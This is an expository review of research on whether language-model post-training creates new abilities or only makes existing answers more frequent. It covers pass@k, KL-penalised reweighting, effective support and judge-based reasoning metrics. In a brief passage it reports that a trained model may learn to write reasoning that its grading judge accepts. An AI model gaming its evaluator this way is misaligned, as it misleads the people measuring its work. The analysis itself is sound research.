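# Telling new capability from better selection in language-model training

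## The two ways a training gain can arise

Developers first pretrain a large language model to continue text, using an enormous body of writing, and then post-train it to follow instructions, write code that runs or solve mathematics problems. Post-training often raises test scores a great deal, but researchers disagree about why. The model may have learned to do something it could not do before, or it may already have been able to produce good answers, mixed in with bad ones, and now produces them more often.

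*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) calls these possibilities capability creation and capability elicitation. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls them support expansion and policy reshaping. Plainer names for them are expansion and reweighting. The difference affects what developers should try next. Zhao and colleagues argue that a model that never comes near a good solution probably needs worked solutions from outside. A model that comes near one but then makes a mistake may gain more from training on its own attempts.

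The baseline for measuring a gain is the base model, which in these studies means the model before the training stage being studied. It may already have had training beyond pretraining. One of the "base" models in *The Invisible Leash* (2025) is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from the worked solutions of a much larger one.

### From tokens to answers

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a function known as softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The generating program draws a token according to those numbers, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure until the answer ends. One complete attempt of this kind is a rollout. The probability of a particular answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,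 each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

π(y) = π(y₁) × π(y₂ given y₁) × π(y₃ given y₁ and y₂) × …

Given a problem, a model defines a probability distribution over the answers it might write. If the problem has a checkable solution, the probabilities of all the correct answers add up to p, the chance that a single rollout succeeds. The average of p over the problems in a test is pass@1, commonly called accuracy.

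In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply example answers and adjust the model's parameters to make those answers more probable. Formally, they minimise the average of −log π(y) over the examples. Li and Liu stress that this formula does not specify where the examples come from. They may resemble the base model's usual output, or they may come from a search program or a stronger model and contain text the base model would almost never write.

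In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model trains on its own attempts. Usually, as *F-GRPO* (2026) describes, the model generates a group of rollouts for each problem, and an automatic check marks each final answer right or wrong. A correct rollout typically earns a reward of 1, and an incorrect one earns 0 or −1. The update then makes the correct rollouts more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. Refinements aside, this procedure directly increases pass@1, as *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out. For one widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that under mild assumptions the success probability settles above that of the reference model. A higher pass@1 after RLVR is therefore to be expected, whichever explanation of it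 is right.

### From 30% to 60%

Suppose pass@1 on a test of 100 problems rises from 30% to 60%. The base model may have had a 30% chance of solving each problem, and the trained model a 60% chance. In that case, the base model could already solve every problem, and training only made it succeed more often. Alternatively, the base model may have always solved 30 of the problems and never solved the other 70, while the trained model always solves 60, including at least 30 that the base model never solved. Pass@1 is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires repeated attempts at each problem.

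The usual tool is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this value over its problems, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, emphasise how much the average can hide. Here are the two histories, and a third, with k = 16.

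| What happened | Base model | Trained model | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better odds everywhere | every problem at 30% | every problem at 60% | 30% → 60% | 99.7% → nearly 100% |
| New problems solved | 30 always, 70 never | 60 always, 40 never | 30% → 60% | 30% → 60% |
| Certainty on some, loss of others | every problem at 30% | 60 always, 40 never | 30% → 60% | 99.7% → 60% |

A developer who looked only at pass@1 would see the same gain in all three cases, including the one in which the model can no longer solve 40 of the problems. Wang and colleagues use this kind of polarisation to explain the finding that base models catch up with their trained versions, and sometimes pass them, when k is large. Real cases look milder than those in the table. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) traces the trained models' deficit at large k to 2–3% of the problems that the base model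 had solved, on which success fell to zero.

Estimating pass@k takes some care. The standard method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who were testing Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on public code, on 164 hand-written programming problems with automatic tests. One could draw k attempts per problem and record whether any of them passes, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues drew a larger number n of attempts (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and worked out what share of all possible groups of k attempts out of the n would contain no correct one. One minus that share is the estimate:

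pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose 2 of 64 attempts at a problem are correct, and we want to estimate pass@16. The fraction C(62, 16)/C(64, 16) simplifies to (48 × 47)/(64 × 63), or about 0.56, so the estimate is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that on average it is neither too high nor too low. Any k of the n attempts are independent, so the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, and the share of such groups in which every attempt fails has the same average. Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate straight into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ consistently gives too low a result. Here the observed rate is 2/64, and that method gives 0.40. Both formulas give zero for every k when all n attempts fail, though the true chance of success per attempt may still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, by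 a bound that *The Invisible Leash* states.

The Codex results also show how much selection can raise a score without further training. One version of the model solved 37.7% of the problems with a single attempt. When the researchers generated 100 attempts per problem and kept the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. When they used the tests to pick a passing attempt, it solved 77.5%. A training method could therefore double the model's score just by teaching it to write on its first attempt a solution it already wrote somewhere in its 100 attempts.

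Results also depend on the sampler's temperature. At a low temperature, the sampler nearly always picks the most likely token, and at a high one it picks unlikely tokens more often. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Comparing a base model with a trained one at a single temperature may therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

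### What counts as already within reach

The base model nearly always gave the new behaviour some probability, so checking for this does not settle whether training added a capability or improved selection. Wahi (2026) explains in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a model with finite scores and no hard exclusions in its sampler gives positive probability to every allowed finite sequence. A program that typed tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would also have a positive probability, 10⁻²⁵⁰, of producing a given 50-token proof, but nobody would say that the program can prove the theorem.

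Some samplers make some answers impossible. Chen and colleagues used one that keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, up to 95% of the total probability. But changing the 95% changes which answers are possible, so what a sampler can produce is a poor definition of what the model can do.

Zhao and colleagues therefore replace strict support with effective support, meaning what the model does with at least some stated minimum frequency. They treat the writing of an answer as a chain of decisions. A state s is the prompt together with the tokens so far, and an action a is the next token. For a fixed collection of prompts, the occupancy d(s, a) is the average share of a rollout's steps that consist of being in state s and taking action a. Effective support at threshold ε is the set of state-action pairs that occur at least that often:

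E = { (s, a) : d(s, a) ≥ ε }

E₀ is this set before training, and E₁ is the set afterwards. Expansion has occurred if E₁ ∖ E₀ contains any pairs, meaning pairs in the later set but not the earlier one. Reweighting is a shift of probability within E₀ ∩ E₁, among things the model did often enough both before and after training. Support loss, which Zhao and colleagues call attrition, consists of the pairs in E₀ ∖ E₁. A single training run can do all three, so Zhao and colleagues ask which kind of change accounts for most of the improvement.

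Whether a gain counts as expansion or reweighting depends on the threshold ε, and much of the disagreement in the field comes from this. For example, training might raise a behaviour from 1 in 10,000 rollouts to most rollouts. This counts as expansion if ε is 1 in 1,000, because the behaviour was outside the support before training, but as reweighting if ε is 1 in 100,000, because it was already inside.

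Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond the model when its success probability is under about 0.023, a figure they derive from 128 failures in a row, and as solvable from 0.125 upward. A problem might have five independent steps, each of which the base model gets right 30% of the time, so that it completes the whole chain with probability 0.3⁵, about 0.0024. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the probability for the chain rises to 0.7⁵, about 0.168. By Wang and colleagues' thresholds, the model has gained a new capability. A critic who accepted all these probabilities but set the threshold at 0.001 would call the same change reweighting, with some justification, because a model with a success rate of 0.0024 solves the problem at least once in 128 attempts about 27% of the time and at least once in 1,000 attempts about 91% of the time.

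The state-action definition is also hard to apply in practice. With 1,000 prompts and answers of 1,000 tokens, even an opening token that the model always writes has an occupancy of only one in a million. A few dozen tokens later, almost every rollout is in a state that no other rollout visits, so nobody can estimate the support set directly for long answers. Zhao and colleagues present the definition as a way to organise comparisons and name pass@k at large k as a workable but incomplete substitute. Others define support over whole answers. *MInTRL* (2026), for instance, applies a threshold ε to complete correct rollouts and distinguishes two levels of it, one for rollouts that sampling can be expected to find and a lower one for rarer rollouts that the model can still learn from.

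### Reaching a partial answer and taking the next step

To solve a problem correctly, a model must reach a useful partial answer, such as the right substitution in an integral, and then take the right step from there. Zhao and colleagues call these prefix reachability and action availability. Counting whole answers obscures this distinction, which the state-action definition preserves.

Two models can both solve a problem 3% of the time for different reasons. One finds the right substitution in only 3% of its rollouts but always finishes correctly when it does. The other finds the substitution in 60% of its rollouts but then goes wrong in 19 cases out of 20. They have the same pass@k for every k, because pass@k depends only on the chance that a single rollout succeeds. A few worked solutions that begin with the substitution might help the first model a lot but the second only a little, since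 the second already finds the substitution in most rollouts and would benefit more from feedback on its later steps. An experimenter can tell the models apart by putting the substitution in the prompt and letting each one continue. The first will then succeed every time and the second 5% of the time.

The two quantities are not independent, since each chosen token becomes part of the next state. A small improvement in one decision therefore changes how often the model reaches each later state. This is how the probability of solving the five-step problem could rise from 0.0024 to 0.168 although no single step more than roughly doubled in probability. Training reweighted individual steps that the model already took 30% of the time, but under Wang and colleagues' thresholds it expanded the support over whole answers. Zhao and colleagues accept that such mixed cases are common. A claim about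 expansion should therefore state the unit of behaviour as well as the threshold.

### How far reweighting alone can go

According to the mathematics of reinforcement learning, reweighting alone can produce a dramatic gain, so a dramatic gain need not involve anything new.

Many post-training methods maximise the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the base model. Let p₀(y) be the base model's probability for answer y, R(y) the reward, and q(y) the new distribution. The objective is

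Σ q(y)·R(y) − β · Σ q(y)·log( q(y) / p₀(y) )

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when q equals p₀ and grows as q moves away from it. The number β sets the price of moving. To find the best q, add a multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, differentiate with respect to each q(y), and set the result to zero:

R(y) − β · log( q(y) / p₀(y) ) − β − λ = 0

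Solving for q(y) gives p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) · exp(−1 − λ/β). The last factor is the same for every answer, so it only serves to make the total equal one, and what remains is

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

The best policy is the base model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. An answer with zero probability under the base model therefore also has zero probability under the best policy.

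Suppose the base model shows a correct behaviour once in 10,000 rollouts, and that behaviour gets reward 1 while everything else gets reward 0. With β = 0.1, its odds are multiplied by exp(10), or about 22,026, and rise from 1:9,999 to about 2.2:1. Pass@1 goes from 0.01% to about 69%, although training has added no new behaviour. An evaluator who drew 256 samples from the base model would have had only about a 2.5% chance of seeing the behaviour at all.

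The outcome is also very sensitive to β. At β = 0.2 the same behaviour would end at about 1.5% of samples, and at β = 0.05 at more than 99.99%. Li and Liu conclude that a sudden jump in a behaviour is not evidence that training created it. A rare answer overtakes a common one when its reward advantage divided by β exceeds the logarithm of the ratio of the common answer's base probability to its own. Near that point, a small change in the reward advantage or β shifts a lot of probability. The formula also limits how much a rare behaviour can gain. At β = 0.1, a behaviour that starts at one in a million samples ends at only about 2%.

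As β shrinks towards zero, the result approaches the base model with the wrong answers filtered out and the correct ones in their original proportions. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses this filtered distribution as an explicit training target. Anyone with the base model and the checker can sample from it without training by generating answers and discarding the failures, though in the example above this takes 10,000 attempts for each success. The benefit of pure reweighting is that it reduces the number of attempts needed.

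This formula describes the optimum, which real training runs may never reach. With groups of 16 rollouts, for example, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 rollouts appears in about one group in 625, and a group without a success gives the update nothing to reinforce.

The form of the equation alone also barely constrains the target distribution, because one can write any target as a reweighting of p₀ by choosing the factors to fit, provided p₀ is positive wherever the target is. Li and Liu do this for SFT. The equation is a meaningful constraint only when the rewards are bounded and β is not tiny, since the probability of one answer relative to another can then grow by at most a factor of exp(1/β).

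The formula also cannot account for support loss. With right-or-wrong rewards, it raises the success probability of every problem that starts between 0 and 1, and it leaves the ratio between any two correct answers unchanged. If training drives the success probability of some problems to zero, the cause must be something other than ideal reweighting. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss to the direction of the divergence that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises, which lets a model concentrate on a few common solutions and neglect the rest. Wang and colleagues attribute it to optimising average reward, because a model that is mastering the dominant tasks may overwrite what it needed for the minority ones. Korbak and colleagues add that, without any penalty, training moves probability away from every answer below the top reward until the model produces only a small set of sequences.

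### Common, rare, blocked and absent behaviours

Li and Liu sort target behaviours by how the base model stands towards them, and get four regimes.

The base model often produces some behaviours under ordinary sampling, and training makes them reliable. Much instruction following and formatting is of this kind. SFT and reinforcement learning should have similar effects on these behaviours, because examples and rewards both reinforce something the model already does.

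Other behaviours are rare but sampled, like the one-in-10,000 behaviour above. They do not show up at pass@1 but do under repeated sampling. Li and Liu consider this the regime that people most easily mistake for creation. Reinforcement learning can also look better than SFT here for the incidental reason that the checker picks out the rare successes, while the SFT examples never included any. A fair comparison would therefore use SFT on the model's own successes, selected by the same checker.

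A behaviour may also require a series of unlikely intermediate steps. Suppose a proof needs five steps and the base model takes each with probability 1%. A complete proof then appears about once in 10¹⁰ rollouts, so training that rewards only the final answer will almost never find it. If the training process can recognise and keep each correct step, each step takes about 100 tries and the whole proof about 500. Search, rewards for intermediate steps and outside tools all work this way, and Li and Liu count such gains as discovery. The boundary with merely rare behaviour isn't sharp, because someone with 10¹¹ samples would probably find the proof without this help. The category therefore has to depend on how the training process found the behaviour rather than on how improbable it was.

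Finally, some behaviours are unsupported. Li and Liu define them by p₀(y) = 0, which is hard to reconcile with their own remark that softmax gives nonzero probability to many sequences. In practice, a behaviour can be treated as unsupported if it never appears in the examples or the rollouts, leaving no instance for SFT to copy or reinforcement learning to reward. A 40-digit access code that occurs nowhere in the training text would be an example. The model can still acquire such a behaviour later, through new data or further pretraining, but the gain should then be attributed to the new information.

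A benchmark gain could come from any of the first three regimes, or from the last if new information came in during training. Zhao and colleagues conclude that progress will probably require three kinds of experiment. Bottleneck-sensitive measurements show whether a model fails because it never reaches a useful partial answer or because it goes wrong after reaching one. In matched regime comparisons, researchers train the same base model by two methods, on the same problems and ideally with the same compute, so that a difference in results reflects the method. In stage-order ablations, they remove, add or reorder training stages to find out which produced the gain.

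## Sampling the base model many times

The most direct way to find out whether a base model could already solve a problem is to let it try hundreds of times. When researchers do this, the trained model usually does much better than its base model with few attempts, but loses its lead as both get more.

The pattern first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* compared an instruction-tuned mathematics model on two benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised Maj@K, the share of problems on which the most common answer among K attempts is correct, but it did not raise pass@K. Suppose 10 of 64 attempts at a problem give the right answer and 15 agree on the same wrong one, so a majority vote fails. If training changes those numbers to 30 and 8, the vote succeeds, but pass@64 counts the problem as solved in both cases.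 The researchers concluded that training had made correct answers the model already gave more frequent and had not improved its fundamental capabilities. They thought their training procedure might be partly responsible, and they planned to try less familiar questions and better search.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked how general the pattern is. For mathematics, they compared base models with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, with no SFT in between. The base models were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a mathematical variant with 7 billion, and LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion. The benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.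 The researchers also tested programming and problems with images, where the starting models had already had some post-training.

The base and trained models received the same prompts and generated up to 16,384 tokens per attempt at a temperature of 0.6. Yue and colleagues left worked examples out of the prompts, although base models often write badly formatted or nonsensical text without them. Each model made 128 attempts per problem on most of the mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on two small competition sets, AIME24 and AMC23.

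The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME24, two especially strong trained models led by nearly 30 points at first, but their base models eventually overtook them.

Yue and colleagues also trained a model, and its results show when the loss begins. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The scores are percentages.

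| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, with almost no loss in pass@256. At step 150, the base model led at k = 256 by 0.8 points (about seven problems) on Omni-MATH and trailed by five problems on MATH500. On Omni-MATH, the next 300 steps added only 3.2 points to pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. In this run, then, the base model's clear advantage at large k came from continuing to train after most of the gain in pass@1.

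Such a curve is also noisiest at its right-hand end. Yue and colleagues set the number of attempts n equal to the largest k they plotted, so at that k there is only one group of k attempts, with nothing to average over. A problem that the model solves once in 256 attempts on average has a 63% chance of counting as solved at pass@256. Differences of a few problems at that end therefore deserve little weight, but the 9-point difference on Minerva is harder to dismiss.

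### The sampling-efficiency gap

If training only teaches a model to choose among answers it could already write, the trained model's success rate with one attempt cannot exceed the base model's with many. Yue and colleagues define the sampling-efficiency gap as the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. To test whether the choice of algorithm matters, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms, using the same problems, eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. The gaps below are differences between their Omni-MATH test scores.

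| Algorithm | pass@1 | pass@256 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 58.9 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 44.0 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 42.3 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 45.3 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 41.0 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 41.1 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 42.6 |

The paper's text gives a narrower range, from 43.9 for GRPO to 42.6 for RLOO, which does not quite match the scores it reports. Either way, the algorithms differ little. Each closed 14 to 18 points of the 59-point gap, even though DAPO generated three to six times as many samples per batch as the others. Ideal reweighting with a very small β would close nearly the whole gap, so these runs fell far short of what selection alone could achieve.

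The size of the gap depends on k, which is 256 here. A larger k would raise the base model's score and widen the gap for every algorithm. PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on Omni-MATH, and all six algorithms did so on MATH500. These margins are a handful of problems, too small to show that training added new capability, but they do not support the claim that base models always score higher at large k.

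### Whether the base model would have written the same answers

Yue and colleagues listed which problems each model solved, since two models with matching totals could have solved different ones. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On part of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

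They then tested whether the trained model's answers looked ordinary to the base model, using perplexity. For an answer y of T tokens to a problem x, this is

PPL(y given x) = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log π(yₜ given x and the tokens before yₜ) )

A perplexity of 1.3 means that the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of 1/1.3, or 77%. Yue and colleagues picked two AIME24 problems at random, generated 16 answers to each from the base model and 16 from the trained model, and computed the base model's perplexity on every answer. The perplexities of the trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers. They infer that the base model was highly likely to generate those answers.

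Two problems are a small sample, and the inference is too strong even for those two. Low perplexity shows only that the answer's tokens are likely on average. An answer of 1,000 tokens with a perplexity of 1.3 still has a probability of only about 10⁻¹¹⁴. If the base model gave one of those tokens a probability of one in a million instead of 77%, the whole answer would become about 770,000 times less likely, but its perplexity would rise only from 1.30 to 1.32. An answer could therefore have low perplexity even if it contained a decisive step that the base model would almost never produce at that point.

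Distillation, in which a model learns from worked solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different curve. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained by reinforcement learning and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The distilled model stayed clearly above the base model at every k they plotted, and they conclude that it had learned new ways of reasoning from its teacher. This shows that some kinds of training can raise a model of that size above the base model's curve. The comparison is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning itself, because different developers trained the two versions and did not match the training problems or the compute.

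### What the inference assumes

If the base model, given enough attempts, solves at least as many problems as the trained model, one can infer from the curves that training only reweighted outputs the base model could already produce. This inference relies on several assumptions.

- The largest k is a sensible boundary for what the base model can do. With 1,024 attempts, the threshold for effective support is in practice about 1 in 1,000 rollouts.
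- The trained model solves no important group of problems that the base model cannot. Average curves cannot establish this, and Yue and colleagues' lists bear it out only for the sets they cover.
- The sampler treats both models fairly. Yue and colleagues found that their base model got worse above a temperature of 1.0, while the trained model stayed fairly stable. They also raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped a little, but it still fell behind at large k.
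- The training run represents what reinforcement learning can do. Going from 8 to 32 rollouts per problem raised pass@k slightly in a shortened run. A small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128 considerably, which is odd for a penalty meant to keep the model close to its base. Some much longer runs, and some experiments with agents that use tools, have produced curves that do not cross.
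- The benchmark leaves room for a difference. On MATH500 both models end above 95%, so their curves have to meet whatever training did.
- A correct final answer shows that the model could solve the problem.

### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

The last assumption has attracted the most criticism. An automatic check of a mathematics problem usually looks only at the final answer, and every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed uniformly among those 1,000 numbers would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts with probability

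1 − (1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.64

Random guessing would pass about 19 of the 30 problems on AIME24 without doing any mathematics, as many as the trained model passes in Yue and colleagues' list. Guessing can contribute more when there are more attempts or fewer plausible answers.

| Attempts | 1,000 equally likely answers | 100 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 15% | 42% |
| 128 | 12% | 72% | 99% |
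| 1,024 | 64% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Real models don't guess uniformly. A model that makes the same mistake in most of its attempts produces few different answers, so it is less likely to hit the right one by luck. If only a tenth of the 1,024 attempts end in a uniform guess, the chance of a hit falls to about 10%. But a lucky hit becomes more likely if the model's reasoning correctly narrows the answer to a two-digit multiple of 5, because only 18 numbers remain.

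*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) attributes its results partly to the small range of possible AIME answers. Reinforcement learning improved pass@8 on the 2025 AIME by 8.3 points but pass@128 by only 1.2, whereas on LiveCodeBench the gain at k = 128 was still 5 points. Uniform guessing can't explain so large a drop in the AIME gain. With 128 attempts, it would produce the right answer to 12% of the problems each model could not otherwise solve, which would shrink the gap only from 8.3 points to about 7.3. Either the guesses were much better than uniform, or the base model actually solved more of the problems as it got more attempts.

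Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the reasoning themselves. On GSM8K, they took the problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts and inspected every trace (the written reasoning before an answer) that reached the correct answer. The base model had 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one trace with correct reasoning. The trained model also had 25, and 23 of them had at least one.

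On AIME24, the researchers first asked the base model to answer without any reasoning. They discarded a problem as guessable if the model got the right number occasionally, in under 5% of attempts. The curves looked much the same on the 18 of 30 problems that remained. Among the hardest of these, the base model had sound reasoning for 5 out of 6 problems, leaving aside one ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 out of 6. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain all of the base model's success at large k. But 5 out of 6 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%, so the sample is too small to show how much luck does explain.

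### Judging the reasoning as well as the answer

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a metric called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if its answer is correct and a judge accepts its chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning. The estimate uses the usual pass@k formula, but replaces the number of correct answers with the number of attempts that pass both checks. If 8 of 1,024 attempts reach the right answer and the judge accepts the reasoning in 2 of those 8, pass@128 is about 66% and CoT-Pass@128 is about 23%.

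The judge is a language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. It is given the problem and the full solution, and is instructed to go through the steps, classify any faults as calculation errors, logical errors, conceptual errors, omissions or others, and finish with a yes or a no. It judges each solution three times. Wen and colleagues then compute the metric under three rules, which accept a solution if any verdict is positive, if most are, or if all are.

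CoT-Pass@K is meant to catch errors like those in one of the base model's solutions to an AIME 2024 problem. The problem concerns rhombi whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The model assumed without justification that the rhombus was a square, and it placed the crossing point of the diagonals somewhere other than the origin. Its algebra still ended at 480, the correct answer, so Pass@K gives the solution full credit, while CoT-Pass@K gives it none.

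Wen and colleagues applied the metric to Qwen2.5-32B and to DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from that base model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Under ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up with the trained model and overtook it, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to K = 1,024. The gap was wider on the 2025 problems, whose solutions the base model could not have memorised because the problems appeared after its training data was collected.

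Results on the other benchmarks changed less. The difference was slight on MATH-500 and AMC23, because the base model solved most of those problems with sound reasoning after enough attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the training set, which consisted of mathematics problems with whole-number answers, whereas Minerva has physics problems and free-form answers. Free-form answers are hard to guess, so luck is unlikely to explain the base model's 9-point lead on Minerva in Yue and colleagues' results.

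The starting model matters as well. Wen and colleagues compared a distilled 7-billion-parameter model with the same model after further reinforcement learning on mathematics, and found no clear gap on AIME at large K, even under CoT-Pass@K. They suspect that distillation had already taught the model most of what answer-only rewards can teach in mathematics. Their evidence for expansion in mathematics therefore comes from one other pair of models, tested on two sets of 30 problems.

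### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

RLVR rewards only the final answer, so it may seem surprising that the reasoning improves. Wen and colleagues offer a short proof. Let p be the chance that a rollout reasons correctly, α the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, and β the chance after flawed reasoning (this β has nothing to do with the KL penalty). GRPO gives each rollout an advantage, its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation σ. For large groups the average advantage is

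(1 − p)(α − β)/σ after correct reasoning, and −p(α − β)/σ after flawed reasoning.

With p = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, these come to about +2.2 and −0.25. As long as α is larger than β, the update pushes towards correct reasoning, even though nobody has checked the reasoning. If flawed reasoning reaches the correct answer more often on some problem, the update pushes towards flawed reasoning instead.

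The proof describes reweighting, since it shows only how p grows once correct reasoning appears among the rollouts. The AIME result supports expansion because the starting frequency was so low. On some problems, the trained model produced acceptable reasoning where the base model had produced none in 1,024 attempts. That counts as expansion at a threshold of about 1 in 1,000, but the base model might have produced acceptable reasoning if sampled 100,000 times.

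Training also leaves much flawed reasoning uncorrected. Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training and tracked the problems that the model learned to answer correctly almost every time. After 400 steps, the judge accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of the correct answers on the median problem. When every answer in a group is correct, they all receive the same reward, so the update can no longer correct the reasoning behind the remaining 30%.

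### How far to trust the judge

The CoT-Pass@K result depends entirely on the judge's verdicts. Wen and colleagues argue that three verdicts keep the errors small, because a judge that wrongly accepts a flawed solution with probability q does so three times in a row with probability q³. For q = 0.1, that is 1 in 1,000. But the calculation assumes that the verdicts are independent, and the same model reads the same text each time. It will probably miss a hard-to-spot mistake on every reading, in which case the rate stays near 1 in 10.

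The errors may also affect the two models differently. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 30% of sound solutions. If the base model has only one sound solution among its 1,024 attempts at a problem, the judge will deny it credit for that problem 30% of the time, but will almost never deny credit to a trained model with 300 sound solutions. False rejections therefore widen the gap in favour of training. False acceptances can narrow it. If the base model reaches the right number by bad reasoning 20 times, and the judge accepts 5% of bad reasoning, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will pass. Determining which effect is larger requires the rates of both kinds of error, measured on both models' solutions.

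Wen and colleagues manually checked the problems where pass@K was small but positive and CoT-Pass@K was zero, and agreed that the errors the judge had found were critical. This check can catch sound reasoning that the judge wrongly rejected, but not flawed reasoning that it wrongly accepted. In the June 2025 version, Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that the judge sometimes gives conflicting verdicts on the same solution. They also mention that the trained model may have learned to write reasoning that this particular judge accepts.

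The paper has some evidence that doesn't depend on the judge. Fine-tuning the original Qwen2.5-32B on solutions that DAPO-Qwen-32B had written for the training problems was enough on its own to nearly reproduce DAPO-Qwen-32B's scores. Solutions from later in training worked better as fine-tuning data than earlier ones, even among solutions the judge had marked as flawed. The judge may therefore often have been flagging an isolated mistake in otherwise useful reasoning.

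Human readers face the same difficulty in deciding what counts as correct. Yue and colleagues print a solution by their 7-billion-parameter base model as an example of correct reasoning on a hard AIME24 problem. The problem asks how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items. After several false starts, the model sets up the right equation, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors of 100 cancel when it subtracts, so it still gets the correct answer, 73. A reader who cares about method can reasonably accept this solution, but a judge told to report calculation errors should reject it. The share of solutions counted as correct reasoning can therefore change a good deal with the marking standard, even if the marker makes no mistakes.

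### Code, where guessing rarely works

Much of this dispute doesn't apply to programming problems, because a program that passes a whole set of tests is unlikely to be a lucky guess. If luck were the main reason base models catch up, trained models should keep their lead on code.

Some models trained with reinforcement learning still beat their starting model when both get many attempts at each problem. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved on distilled models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on LiveCodeBench, at 8 to 64 attempts per problem. Wen and colleagues extended the comparison for the smaller model to 1,024 attempts on six versions of the benchmark and found a clear improvement on most of them. They found the same with Skywork-OR1, which another group trained from the same distilled model. On the latest version, Skywork-OR1's lead at high numbers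 of attempts came entirely from medium and hard problems, because it and the distilled model both solved nearly all the easy ones.

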